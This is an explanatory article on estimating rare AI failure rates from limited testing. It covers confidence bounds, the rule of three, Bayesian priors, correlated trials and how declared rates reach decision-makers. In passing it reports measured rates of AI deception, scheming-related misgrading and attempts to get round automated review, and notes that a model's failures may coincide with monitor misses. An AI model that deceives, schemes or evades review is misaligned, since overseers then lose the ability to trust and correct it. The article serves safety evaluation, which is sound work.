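# Estimating rare AI failures from limited testing, and how much weight deployment decisions should give them

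## What is a declared failure rate, and who has to act on it?

A failure rate is the probability that a system fails on a single use. Evaluators of AI systems estimate it by running the system many times and dividing the number of runs that end in a defined kind of failure by the total number of runs. This works well for common failures. Rare failures often occur only once or twice in testing, or not at all, and somebody still has to decide whether the system is fit for use. Insurers, drug regulators and the engineers who certify aircraft software faced this problem long before AI developers did, and much of the theory comes from them.

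A *trial* is one test run or one use of the system, which either fails or does not. The *record* is the finite series of trials and the failures observed in them. The *evaluator* is the person or body that tests the system and states a failure probability per trial, called the *declared rate*. The *decision-maker* is the person or body that decides on deployment and answers for the consequences, such as a company's executives or, in some industries, a regulator. *Exposure* is the number of uses the system will have in deployment. It is usually far larger than the number of trials in the record, so a rate that looks negligible in testing can still mean many failures.

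*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) collects some recent examples of reported failure rates. OpenAI used a monitor to look for deception in its o1 model's answers to 100,000 synthetic prompts, and reported that the monitor flagged 0.17% of them. A study of training against scheming (the covert pursuit of aims that a model's developer did not intend) reported no misgrading in 2,800 runs of a version of OpenAI's o4-mini. The system card for GPT-6 Astra, which is OpenAI's safety report on that model, gives a rate of 0.0% for attempts to get round an automated review. The o1 figure is based on about 170 flagged answers, while the other two are based on none. After finding no failures in 2,000 runs of their own experiment, Reichherzer and colleagues remarked that "zero is not a rate", meaning that such a result supports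 only an upper limit. Medicine has had the same problem. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), early drug approvals took the absence of adverse events in small trials as evidence of safety, and thalidomide was among the failures that followed.

### What the number depends on

Kaur points out that a declared failure rate depends on the system and also on how the testers try to provoke harm, the scoring rule, the threat they have in mind and how they sample. Changing any of these changes the rate, even though the model is the same.

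Changing only the scoring rule can reverse which of two models fails more often. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports on 9,000 answers per model to the same 90 prompts. If incoherent text counts as failure, the open-weight model GPT-OSS fails 6.10% of the time and Gemma almost never does. If failure means not refusing, Gemma fails 14.14% of the time, much more often than GPT-OSS.

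The evaluator must also choose what counts as one trial. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) suggests measuring flight-control software's failure rate per flight instead of per hour, because the danger is greatest at take-off and landing. For an AI agent that works on its own for an afternoon, a trial might be a single action or the whole task, and the failure rate per task will normally be higher than the rate per action.

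The result also depends on how many times the evaluator asks each question. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful questions to several safety-trained models. When they took one answer to each question, choosing the most likely word at every step, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully. When they drew 10,000 random answers to each question, 74.0% of the questions produced at least one harmful answer. These percentages measure different things, and for many of the questions the rate of harmful answers is very low. But a decision-maker who saw only the 1.6% figure would have had little idea that repeated sampling could produce harmful answers to so many of the questions.

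### Who counts and who decides

In some industries, a declared rate reaches the decision-maker as part of a *safety case*. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines this as a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended setting. Typically, the developer writes it before a major decision, an independent third party reviews it, and a board of directors or a regulator then decides. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) say the British nuclear industry formally adopted the practice in 1965. They criticise AI safety cases for relying too heavily on tests made just before release. An aircraft, they argue, is safe to fly because of decisions its makers took throughout development, rather than because it passed its test flights.

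Evaluators can answer the technical question of how low a failure rate the evidence supports, but decision-makers must judge how much risk to accept. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, argue that when no feasible evidence could support a very strict requirement, it may be better to openly set a looser one, as a social and political choice about acceptable risk, than to stretch the evidence. Decision-makers can only make that choice if they know how firm the evidence is. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, observe that the executives who make these decisions may have little technical background, and recommend telling them both the safety claim and how much confidence it deserves. They give the analogy of a forecaster who predicts sun and whose predictions of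 sun have come true 19 times in 20. The 95% describes the forecaster's reliability and is separate from the forecast itself. A declared failure rate likewise needs to be accompanied by a number for how much confidence it deserves.

The people who need the second number often never get it. In *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, Choi (2026) studied fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, where a trial is one complete training run. Choi read the published documentation of 300 fine-tuned language models and found none that gave the probability of a failed run. The people who do the training are best placed to count failed runs, but those who rely on the retrained model suffer the consequences. Choi proposes documentation that records who set the tolerated risk and who accepted it.

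### Known rates and estimated rates

Textbook problems about chance usually start with a known rate. The economist Frank Knight contrasted them with practical life in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). If we know that a die is perfect, the chance of a six is one in six, and Knight wrote that it would be ridiculous to throw it a few hundred thousand times to find out. An insurer can't work out the chance that a building will burn down by reasoning alone, so it has to collect statistics on buildings that are more or less alike. Even good statistics yield only "a probability as to what the true probability is".

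In laboratory studies of choice under risk, the experimenter designs the lottery and so knows the odds and can announce them. *What are we weighting for?* (Peters, Adamou and colleagues, 2020) contrasts the experimenter with a person who must estimate the odds from a finite series of observations and bear the consequences. If an event happens in 0.1% of cases over the long run, about 99.5% of series of 100 observations will contain it once or not at all. Anyone who estimates the rate from one of these series by dividing the count by 100 will conclude either that the event is impossible or that it is ten times as common as it is. For this reason, Peters and colleagues note that "10 out of 100", which includes the sample size, is more informative than "0.1".

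The evaluator of an AI system, like the experimenter, reports a failure rate to somebody else. But nobody designed the system to fail at a chosen rate, so the evaluator had to infer it from a record, as the decision-maker would have had to.

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) distinguishes randomness, or aleatoric uncertainty, from ignorance, or epistemic uncertainty. A person who speaks no Swahili may be as unsure whether *kichwa* means "head" or "tail" as they are about the result of a coin toss, but a dictionary can resolve only the first uncertainty. A failure rate involves both kinds. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) uses the example of an unfamiliar coin. You can learn a good deal about its bias from a thousand flips, but the next flip will be as random as ever. Likewise, more testing reduces ignorance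 of the failure rate but can't identify which use will fail.

The difference between the two kinds of uncertainty matters to a decision-maker when the choice can wait. They can order more tests, or release the system to a few users first, but these steps are worthwhile only if evidence can reduce the uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman report a common argument that the difference doesn't matter to someone who has to choose at once. Knight gives the example of a man who knows that an urn holds red and black balls but not how many of each, and who has to bet as though the chances were even.

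Statisticians describe uncertainty about a rate with probability distributions. A *prior* is a distribution over the possible rates before anyone has looked at the record. In an example from *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), an assessor is 90% confident, before any operational testing, that a program fails on at most 1 in 1,000 demands, partly because its developers had to meet a strict engineering standard. The *posterior* is the distribution after the assessor takes the record into account. Its mean, the *expected rate*, is the probability of failure on the next use.

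The *upper confidence bound* is the highest failure rate consistent with the test record at a stated confidence level, and an evaluator can compute it without a prior. If the true rate were above a 95% bound, a record with so few failures would occur less than 5% of the time. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that the true rate lies below the bound, because a claim of that kind requires a prior.

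### One record, three descriptions

Suppose an evaluator runs a system 10,000 times and sees no failure. The developer plans one million uses. Most possible failures would be a nuisance, but one kind would be catastrophic.

The evaluator can report a failure rate of 0%, which correctly describes the record because no trial failed. The evaluator can also report that the rate is below 0.03%, the 95% upper confidence bound for this many trials with no failures. Or the evaluator can warn of possibly hundreds of failures in one million uses, because 0.03% of one million is 300. All three statements are accurate and come from the same count, but a board that heard only the first might well decide differently from one that heard only the last.

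The warning describes 300 failures as a possibility, not a forecast. The true rate might be one in 100,000, which would produce about ten failures on average, or one in a million, which would produce about one. An evaluator running 10,000 trials would see no failures around 90% of the time at the higher rate and 99% of the time at the lower one, so the trials do very little to tell the two rates apart.

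The expected number of failures is the failure rate multiplied by the exposure, so even a very small rate can produce many failures. Angell and colleagues give the case of a model that answers a million queries a day with a one-in-a-million chance of harm on each. It produces one harmful output a day on average, and if the queries are independent, the chance of at least one on a given day is about 63%. The paper puts this chance at roughly 1, using an approximation that holds only when the expected number is well below one. Exposure also matters at the far smaller rates used in civil aviation. Littlewood and Strigini calculated in 1993 that a system with one catastrophic failure per billion hours would have about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. They thought this a reasonable requirement because each aircraft carries many such systems.

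For the nuisance failures in the running example, the expected number is most of what the decision-maker needs. For catastrophic failures, the concern is whether even one will occur, and the test record is weakest as evidence about that. The evaluator saw no catastrophic failures, but the bound on their rate alone is still 0.03%, the same as for all failures together. If the true rate of catastrophe were one in a million, the chance of at least one over the planned uses would be about 63%, yet 99 out of 100 evaluators running the same 10,000 trials would have seen none. Buhl and colleagues, sketching what a safety case might promise, suggest a probability below one in ten million per year of an event that kills 1,000 people or more. If the million uses took one year, that would require a rate of about one in ten trillion per use. The bound from 10,000 clean trials is about three billion times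 higher.

Even this bound holds only if the trials are independent, the evaluator recognises any failure that occurs, and the test inputs resemble those the system will meet in use. None of these conditions can be confirmed from the record. A difference between test and deployment conditions, called *distribution shift*, can make the true failure rate in use higher than any bound calculated from the tests. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a study of statistical certificates for AI agents, identifies the main risk of these certificates as people treating them as unconditional claims of safety. The running example assumes that all the conditions hold, so 0.03% is a favourable reading of the record.

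Whoever must approve or refuse the million uses therefore needs to know how uncertain the declared rate is, and whether that uncertainty is a reason to give the worst outcomes more weight than their expected rate would. The second question is more disputed. In experiments, people often choose as if small stated probabilities were larger than stated, a pattern known as *probability weighting*. Behavioural economists have usually classed it as an error, but Peters and colleagues think it may be a sensible response from people who have only a finite record to go on and who will bear the consequences themselves.

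## What do zero or a few failures in testing show about the true rate?

The 0.03% bound in the running example comes from a short calculation. Suppose the system fails on each trial with probability *p*. If the trials are independent, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which shrinks as the failure rate rises. The evaluator looks for the rate at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

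(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and when *p* is small the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, so the solution is about 3/*n*. For 10,000 trials with no failures, that is 3 in 10,000, or 0.03%.

Hanley and Lippman-Hand published this shortcut, the *rule of three*, in 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were claiming zero deaths for new keyhole operations. None of the published series it examined reported a major blood vessel injury that killed a patient or led to the loss of a limb, but the upper bounds on that risk ranged from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100, depending on the series. A higher bound meant only that the series had fewer patients, not that the surgeon was more dangerous.

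The arithmetic is the same for AI. AdvBench, a public benchmark that Kaur uses as an example, has 520 prompts, so a model that fails on none of them could still fail on up to 0.57% of similar prompts. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026), Sheahan and Carroll of OpenAI had each of five models generate new answers to about 100,000 public conversations. With that many trials, a kind of misbehaviour with a true rate of 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

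### One or two failures

If failures occur, the evaluator can use a method that Clopper and Pearson described in 1934. It replaces the chance of no failures with the chance of at most the observed number of failures. For one failure, this is (1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹, the chance of none plus the chance of exactly one. Setting this to 0.05 gives an upper bound on *p* of about 4.7/*n*. For two failures, the bound is about 6.3/*n*.

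In the running example, one failure would raise the bound from 0.030% to 0.047%, and two would raise it to 0.063%, or 630 failures in a million uses. The observed rate, which is failures divided by tests, would change much more abruptly, from zero to 1 in 10,000 and then to 2 in 10,000.

If testing produces no failures, the lower bound on the failure rate is zero, as *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out, so the system might never fail. A single failure rules that out but leaves a wide range of possible rates. After one failure in 10,000 trials, the 95% lower bound is about 0.0005%, or five expected failures in a million uses, and the upper bound is about 470 in a million.

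Evaluators should say which kind of bound they are reporting. Statistical software often gives a two-sided 95% interval by default, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. When testing finds no failures, the upper end of this interval is 3.7/*n*.

Tolerating failures requires more test runs. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) gives the exact numbers for a 1% bound as 299 runs if none fails and 473 if one does. *CORE-RL* (2026), which deals with systems trained by reinforcement learning, gives 45 trials with no failures and 132 with three for a 5% bound at 90% confidence. Three failures in 132 trials is 2.3%, so the observed rate still has to be less than half the rate the evaluator wants to certify.

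An evaluator who plans only enough tests to meet the target with zero failures is relying on the true failure rate being much lower than the target. The chance of seeing zero failures is only 22% if the true rate is half the target, and 74% if it is a tenth of the target.

### What the 95% refers to

The 95% describes how often the method gives a bound that holds, not the probability that a particular rate lies below its bound. If many evaluators tested many systems and calculated their bounds this way, at least 95% of the bounds would be above the true rates. An evaluator who reports separate 95% bounds for 20 kinds of failure should be prepared for one of them to be too low.

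The bound is also a poor guide to what will probably happen. Iwasaki and Yoshida (2005), in *Statistical Inference for the Occurrence Probability of Rare Events*, interpret the rule of three as meaning that after no adverse events in *n* patients, three events in another *n* would be quite possible. The chance of three or more would be 58% if the true rate were exactly at the bound, but the true rate may be far lower.

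Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, warn that using upper bounds to be cautious can backfire when later decisions rely on them. For example, a decision-maker who compares two systems by their upper bounds will tend to reject the one with fewer tests, even if it is safer.

### Why rare rates are hard to estimate

The usual measure of error in an estimated rate is its standard error, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 10,000 trials and a true rate of 1%, the evaluator will see about 100 failures, and the standard error is 0.1 percentage points, a tenth of the rate. With a true rate of 0.01%, the evaluator will see about one failure. The standard error falls to 0.01 percentage points, but that is as large as the rate itself.

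As failures become rarer, the absolute error shrinks and the relative error grows. The relative error is roughly one divided by the square root of the expected number of failures, so getting it down to 10% takes about 100 failures. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that this takes ten million runs for a rate of 1 in 100,000. Decision-makers usually care about relative error, because if the estimated rate is three times too low, their forecast of failures in deployment will be too.

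The table gives the approximate number of independent trials for each purpose.

| Failure rate | Trials to bound it at 95%, no failures | Same, one failure | Same, two failures | Trials to estimate it with 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³) | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 | 1 million |
| 1 in 100,000 (10⁻⁵) | 300,000 | 470,000 | 630,000 | 10 million |
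| 1 in a million (10⁻⁶) | 3 million | 4.7 million | 6.3 million | 100 million |
| 1 in 10 million (10⁻⁷) | 30 million | 47 million | 63 million | 1 billion |

Tests with no failures are especially poor at distinguishing rates that are close together. Kaur considers someone who wants to know whether a model's failure rate is 0.1% or 0.05%. If they start out thinking the two are equally likely, then after 520 trials without a failure they should still give the higher rate a probability of about 44%. When one rate is twice the other, even 100,000 trials without a failure can't halve the odds of the higher rate if it is below about 1.4 in 100,000.

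Many published error bars are useless for rare failures. The standard error bar is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which assumes the estimate is normally distributed. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this method for language-model evaluations in general. But when the observed rate is zero, the estimated standard error is also zero, so the error bar has no width. With one failure in 10,000 trials, the bar extends below zero.

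*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested confidence intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT) on simulated evaluations with known true rates. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they did worse. The simulated rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, so few of them were close to zero, where the intervals are less reliable. For a true rate of 1 in 10,000 and 10,000 trials, the intervals would contain the true rate only about 63% of the time, mostly because 37% of such tests would produce no failures and therefore an interval containing only zero. The paper's full title warns against using the CLT with "fewer than a few hundred datapoints", but for rare failures the intervals' reliability depends on the number of failures, and even 10,000 trials may produce too few.

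Bowyer and colleagues prefer Bayesian intervals or Wilson's 1927 method because Clopper–Pearson intervals tend to be wider than necessary. The choice makes little difference when testing finds no failures, since Wilson's one-sided 95% bound is then about 2.7/*n*.

### What the calculation assumes

The formula (1 − *p*)ⁿ uses the same failure rate *p* for every trial. If the rate varies between kinds of use and the trials are independent, 3/*n* still bounds the average rate over the mix tested, but not the rate for any one kind. If 500 of the 10,000 trials were medical questions, the bound for medical questions is 3/500, or 0.6%. If users ask a different mix of questions, the average changes too, which is one form of distribution shift.

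The evaluator must also notice the failures. If an automated judge catches only half of them, the bound doubles to 0.06%.

Evaluators have to fix the rule for when to stop testing in advance. Suppose an evaluator plans 299 runs to show that a failure rate is below 1%, sees one failure, and then extends the test to 473 runs because one failure is acceptable at that number. Each plan alone would wrongly pass a system with a true rate of 1% about 5% of the time. Switching from the first to the second raises that to about 7.6%. Restarting the count after every failure is worse, because an evaluator who keeps doing so will eventually get a clean record from almost any system.

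### Ten thousand runs from 100 prompts

Evaluations of language models violate the independence assumption more often than any other. Suppose the 10,000 trials in the running example consist of 100 answers to each of 100 prompts drawn at random from those that users will send.

If some prompts always cause a failure and the rest never do, the extra answers to each prompt add no information. The evaluator effectively has 100 trials, and the bound is 3%, or 30,000 failures in a million uses. If a bad prompt instead causes a failure in 10% of answers, a hundred answers would almost certainly expose it, so the evaluator can conclude that at most 3% of prompts are bad and that the overall failure rate is at most 0.3%. This is ten times the bound from 10,000 independent trials. If a bad prompt causes a failure in only 1% of answers, the evaluator will miss it 37% of the time, and the bound is about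 0.05%.

The *effective sample size* is the number of independent trials that would be equally informative. Here it is 100 if bad prompts always fail, about 1,000 if they fail 10% of the time, and about 6,400 if they fail 1% of the time. If the evaluator had used 10,000 different prompts once each, the bound would have been 0.03% in all three cases. Repeated answers are still useful for measuring how often a particular prompt causes harm, since Angell and colleagues found that some prompts produced harmful answers only after 10,000 or more attempts.

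An evaluator can't estimate how strongly failures cluster from a test with no failures. Miller corrects the standard error for any correlation between results on related questions. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the corrected error was three times the uncorrected one, as if the test had a ninth as many questions. But when every trial succeeds, all the results are identical and the corrected error is also zero, so the evaluator has to judge the clustering from other evidence.

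Some of that evidence suggests that failures cluster strongly. Kim and colleagues took school maths problems and generated about 100,000 versions of each by changing the names and numbers. On one problem, 82% of the failures by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b came from versions in which the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. For two other models, a single value accounted for 81% and 86% of failures on certain problems. On some problems, failures were much more evenly spread. The researchers counted a failure only when the most common of several answers was wrong, which removes occasional slips and makes the clustering stronger.

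*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* compared GPT-OSS and Gemma using almost the same design as this example, with 9,000 answers to 90 prompts. The paper acknowledges that its uncertainty estimates may be optimistic if repeated answers are correlated.

Failures can also cluster in time, for instance when an AI agent makes a mistake and all its later steps build on it. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* analyses a model in which one failure can make the next more likely. If a failure has a 90% chance of being followed by another, 10,000 clean trials give about as much evidence as 1,000 independent ones. In the extreme case, where the system either always works or always fails, they give only as much evidence as one trial. A system with a 10% chance of always failing would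 then have a 90% chance of a clean record, however long the test.

A test with 10,000 different prompts may still use only one style of prompt, one automated judge and one setting for the randomness of answers. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) shows that adding more items does not reduce the error from such choices. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Messing as showing that the standard errors reported in typical language model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

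### Why an update restarts the record

Developers usually fix the system after a failure, so the earlier trials tested a version that no longer exists. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, treat a program after each repair as a new program with its own failure rate. They give data from an experiment in which Nagel and Skrivan measured one program's failure rate as they removed its bugs. Removing the third bug cut the rate from 11% to 0.26% and removing the fourth cut it only to 0.21%, and neither new rate could have been worked out from the trials before the repair.

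An update can also introduce new failures. Sheahan and Carroll describe a behavior that first appeared in OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Thinking, which learned to call its search tool superficially, as if it were a calculator. Tests of earlier models that found no failures could not have bounded how often the new model would do this.

If a developer updates a model every month and the evaluator runs 10,000 trials on each version, the upper bound on the current version's failure rate will never fall below 0.03%, even after years without a failure. The evaluator can count the older trials only by assuming that the updates did not make the system worse. That assumption may be reasonable, but it needs separate evidence.

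### Butler and Finelli on the limits of testing

Butler and Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, argued that testing cannot establish the very low failure rates that life-critical software needs. Their main example is a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. It would run for an average of ten billion hours, or more than a million years, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years to appear, and a single failure would give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

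They considered whether engineers could extrapolate from the improvement after each repair. They fitted a trend to data from six programs and estimated how many bugs would have to be fixed before the predicted failure rate met the target. Finding the last of those bugs alone would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years of testing, depending on the program.

Another idea was to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the output that most versions agreed on. If each version fails on one in a million inputs and the failures are independent, two will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But programmers may make the same mistakes. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than they would expect if the versions failed independently. To show that shared failures are rare enough, engineers would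 have to test for them directly, which takes as long as testing the whole system. AI developers face the same difficulty if they multiply a model's failure rate by the miss rate of the monitor that checks it, because inputs that cause the model to fail may also cause the monitor to miss the failure.

Butler and Finelli allowed one exception. Testing can establish very low failure rates if a system receives inputs rarely and engineers can test it much faster than it will operate. In their calculation, a system that receives one input a month, with each input taking a tenth of a second to test, would need only 16 days of testing. Flight-control software receives ten or more inputs a second, so the exception does not apply to it.

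It is more useful to AI evaluators, who can run many copies of a model in parallel. Thirty million short conversations would be enough to bound a rate at 1 in 10 million, if the trials were independent and someone could judge all the answers. If each trial were an hour-long agent task, the same bound would take 10,000 copies about four months. But the running example needed a rate of one in ten trillion per use to meet the target that Buhl and colleagues suggested for catastrophes. Bounding the rate that low would take about 950 years at 1,000 trials a second.

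Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers must either accept a requirement loose enough to test or give up on measuring the failure rate by experiment, and they found neither option appealing. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise held that only "relatively modest" claims of reliability can be scientifically justified. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, agreed that measurement will not be practical for every system but showed that it is possible in at least one meaningful case. Ashmore worried that standards will omit measurement because it is sometimes impractical, and that engineers who merely follow the standard will then miss chances to reduce risk where measurement is possible.

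## How much does the answer depend on what was believed before testing?

Testing alone can't establish very low failure rates, but evaluators usually know something about a system before the first trial, such as how its developers built it and how similar systems have performed. In Bayesian statistics, an evaluator expresses this knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates, and updates it on the test results. The prior hardly matters when testing has produced many failures, but when it has produced none, two evaluators with the same results and different priors can reach very different estimates.

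### Updating on a clean record

For failure rates, statisticians usually choose a prior from the *Beta* family. A Beta distribution has two parameters, *a* and *b*, and its density at a rate *p* is proportional to

*p*ᵃ⁻¹(1 − *p*)ᵇ⁻¹

To update it, the evaluator multiplies this by the probability of the record, which for *n* clean trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The product is

*p*ᵃ⁻¹(1 − *p*)ᵇ⁺ⁿ⁻¹

This is another Beta distribution, with *b* + *n* in place of *b*. Each clean trial adds one to *b*, and each failure adds one to *a*. The mean of a Beta distribution is *a*/(*a* + *b*), so the expected failure rate after *n* clean trials is *a*/(*a* + *b* + *n*).

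Setting *a* and *b* to 1 gives the *uniform prior*, under which all failure rates from 0 to 100% are equally likely. After *n* clean trials, the expected rate is 1/(*n* + 2). The *Jeffreys prior* sets both to one half, which puts more weight on rates near 0% and 100%. The expected rate is then 0.5/(*n* + 1). In the running example of 10,000 clean trials and a million planned uses, the uniform prior gives about 100 expected failures and the Jeffreys prior about 50.

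Neither of these two priors is neutral about rare failures, although evaluators often choose one of them to avoid favouring any particular rate. Before testing starts, someone with a uniform prior expects half of all uses to fail, and thinks there is only a 1 in 10,000 chance that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. Under the Jeffreys prior, that chance is about 64 times higher, but still below 1%.

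The choice of prior makes a smaller relative difference as testing finds more failures. One failure in 10,000 trials would give 200 expected failures under the uniform prior and 150 under the Jeffreys prior, while ten failures would give 1,100 and 1,050.

The uniform prior also gives a 95% probability that the rate is below 0.03%, the same number as the upper confidence bound. Under the Jeffreys prior, the corresponding limit is 0.019%.

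### Allowing for a system that cannot fail

Neither prior gives any probability to a failure rate of exactly zero. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 1% chance that the system cannot fail at all, and spreads the other 99% uniformly over all failure rates from 0 to 1. A system that cannot fail always produces a clean record. Under the uniform part of the prior, the average chance of 10,000 clean trials is 1 in 10,001. The clean record raises the probability that the system cannot fail from 1% to 99%. The expected number of failures in a million uses is then about one, compared with 100 under the uniform prior alone.

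This happens because most of the rates in the uniform part are so high that they would almost never produce a clean record. Suppose the evaluator instead believes that a system capable of failing does so once in 100,000 uses. A clean record is then about 90% likely even if the system can fail, so the probability that it cannot fail rises only from 1% to 1.1%. The expected number of failures is about ten.

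An evaluator would need good grounds for assigning any probability to a failure rate of exactly zero. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, include confidence in a system's perfection among the beliefs an evaluator might start from, since engineers of conventional safety software do aim to remove every fault. For neural networks, however, Zhao and colleagues identify a part of the error that no training can remove, because people sometimes disagree about the correct answer. Whatever probability the evaluator initially gives to perfection, a single failure reduces it to zero.

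### How long a clean run will last

A decision-maker may want to know the chance that the next *m* uses will all succeed. For a known rate this is (1 − *p*)ᵐ, and for an unknown one the evaluator averages it over the posterior. Under a uniform prior, that means dividing the average of (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁺ᵐ by the average of (1 − *p*)ⁿ. These averages are 1/(*n* + *m* + 1) and 1/(*n* + 1), so the chance of *m* more successes is

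(*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1)

If *m* equals *n*, this probability is about one half. A system with 10,000 clean trials has an even chance of completing another 10,000 without a failure, and the same is true for 100 trials or 100 million. After 10,000 clean trials, the chance of no failures stays at 95% or higher for only about the next 526 uses, roughly a nineteenth of the number of trials. A 95% chance of a million clean uses would require 19 million clean trials. Under the Jeffreys prior, the chance that a clean run will double in length is higher, at 71%.

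Littlewood and Strigini applied the same reasoning to safety-critical software that runs continuously. If the software has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, and the evaluator knew almost nothing about its failure rate beforehand, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). An even chance of a billion more hours without failure therefore requires a billion failure-free hours of testing. A strong prior can replace much of this testing, but then nearly all of the confidence comes from the prior. To claim an even chance of lasting a million hours after only 1,000 hours of testing, an evaluator must have believed before testing that the software had an even chance of lasting about 999,000 hours.

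Littlewood and Strigini then considered whether such a strong belief could come from the developer's earlier products. If all of them met their targets and the evaluator starts with a uniform prior over the developer's success rate, the formula with *m* = 1 gives the chance that the next product will too. Ten successes out of ten give 11/12, or 92%, and few developers could prove even that many. Using this belief as the prior for testing the new product would help, but not dramatically.

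The history of debugging gives even less assurance about rare failures. In data from one command-and-control system, the total testing time after 40 failures was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, the ratio was about 70. The faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so each later repair improves the system less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

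### Conservative Bayesian inference

Evaluators can rarely justify every detail of a prior. *Conservative Bayesian inference*, a method that Littlewood, Strigini and their colleagues developed, requires only a partial belief, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000". Many priors fit that statement, and the method finds the one that gives the least favourable answer to the decision-maker's question.

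Take the record of 10,000 clean trials, and suppose the evaluator wants to claim that the rate is no higher than 3 in 10,000. The worst prior consists of just two possible rates:

- It puts 90% of the probability on a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000. Of all the rates that the evaluator's belief covers, this one is the least likely to produce a clean record. The chance is 37%.
- It puts the other 10% just above 3 in 10,000. Of all the rates that would make the claim false, this one is the most likely to produce a clean record. The chance is 5%.

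Multiplying each prior probability by the chance of a clean record gives 0.331 and 0.005. The first is 98.5% of their sum, so the evaluator can be at least 98.5% confident in the claim, whatever the rest of their prior looks like.

The evaluator can't use the same belief to claim a rate below 1 in 10,000, however many clean trials there are, because the belief allows the whole 90% to sit at exactly 1 in 10,000. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) regard this as a strength of the method, because the evaluator never claims more than the stated belief can support.

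The worst prior depends on the question. If the decision-maker wants the expected number of failures in a million uses, the worst prior puts the remaining 10% probability on a failure rate of about 2 in 10,000, and the answer is 104. That is slightly more than under the uniform prior, so 90% confidence in 1 in 10,000 gives no improvement by this measure. With 90% confidence in 1 in 100,000, the answer would be 14. Zhao and colleagues warn that evaluators who reuse the worst prior from one question for another will be too optimistic. In the 1 in 10,000 case the error is small, 103 failures instead of 104.

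Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculated how much the finer details of a prior affect the amount of testing needed. With a uniform prior, 4,602 clean trials make it 99% likely that the next 46 will succeed. They then kept only the probabilities that the uniform prior assigns to three ranges of failure rate: below one in a million, between that and a second threshold, and above the second threshold. With only these probabilities, an evaluator needs between 39,000 and 47,000 clean trials to reach the same 99%, depending on the second threshold. So an evaluator who picks the uniform prior for convenience avoids about nine-tenths of the testing because of details they may have no evidence for.

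After one failure, the uniform prior requires 9,229 trials in total, and the conservative method requires between 52,000 and 63,000. Both calculations still count the failure and assume that repairing the fault changed nothing. Salako and Muhammad cite work by Littlewood and Wright showing that this approach is more cautious than restarting the count after the repair.

### When the kind of failure is uncertain

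A safety monitor in a self-driving car can fail by braking when there is no danger or by missing a real danger. Its log may record only that it failed. Even with a full log, the type of failure can be hard to establish, because when the monitor brakes and nothing bad happens, analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened if it hadn't braked.

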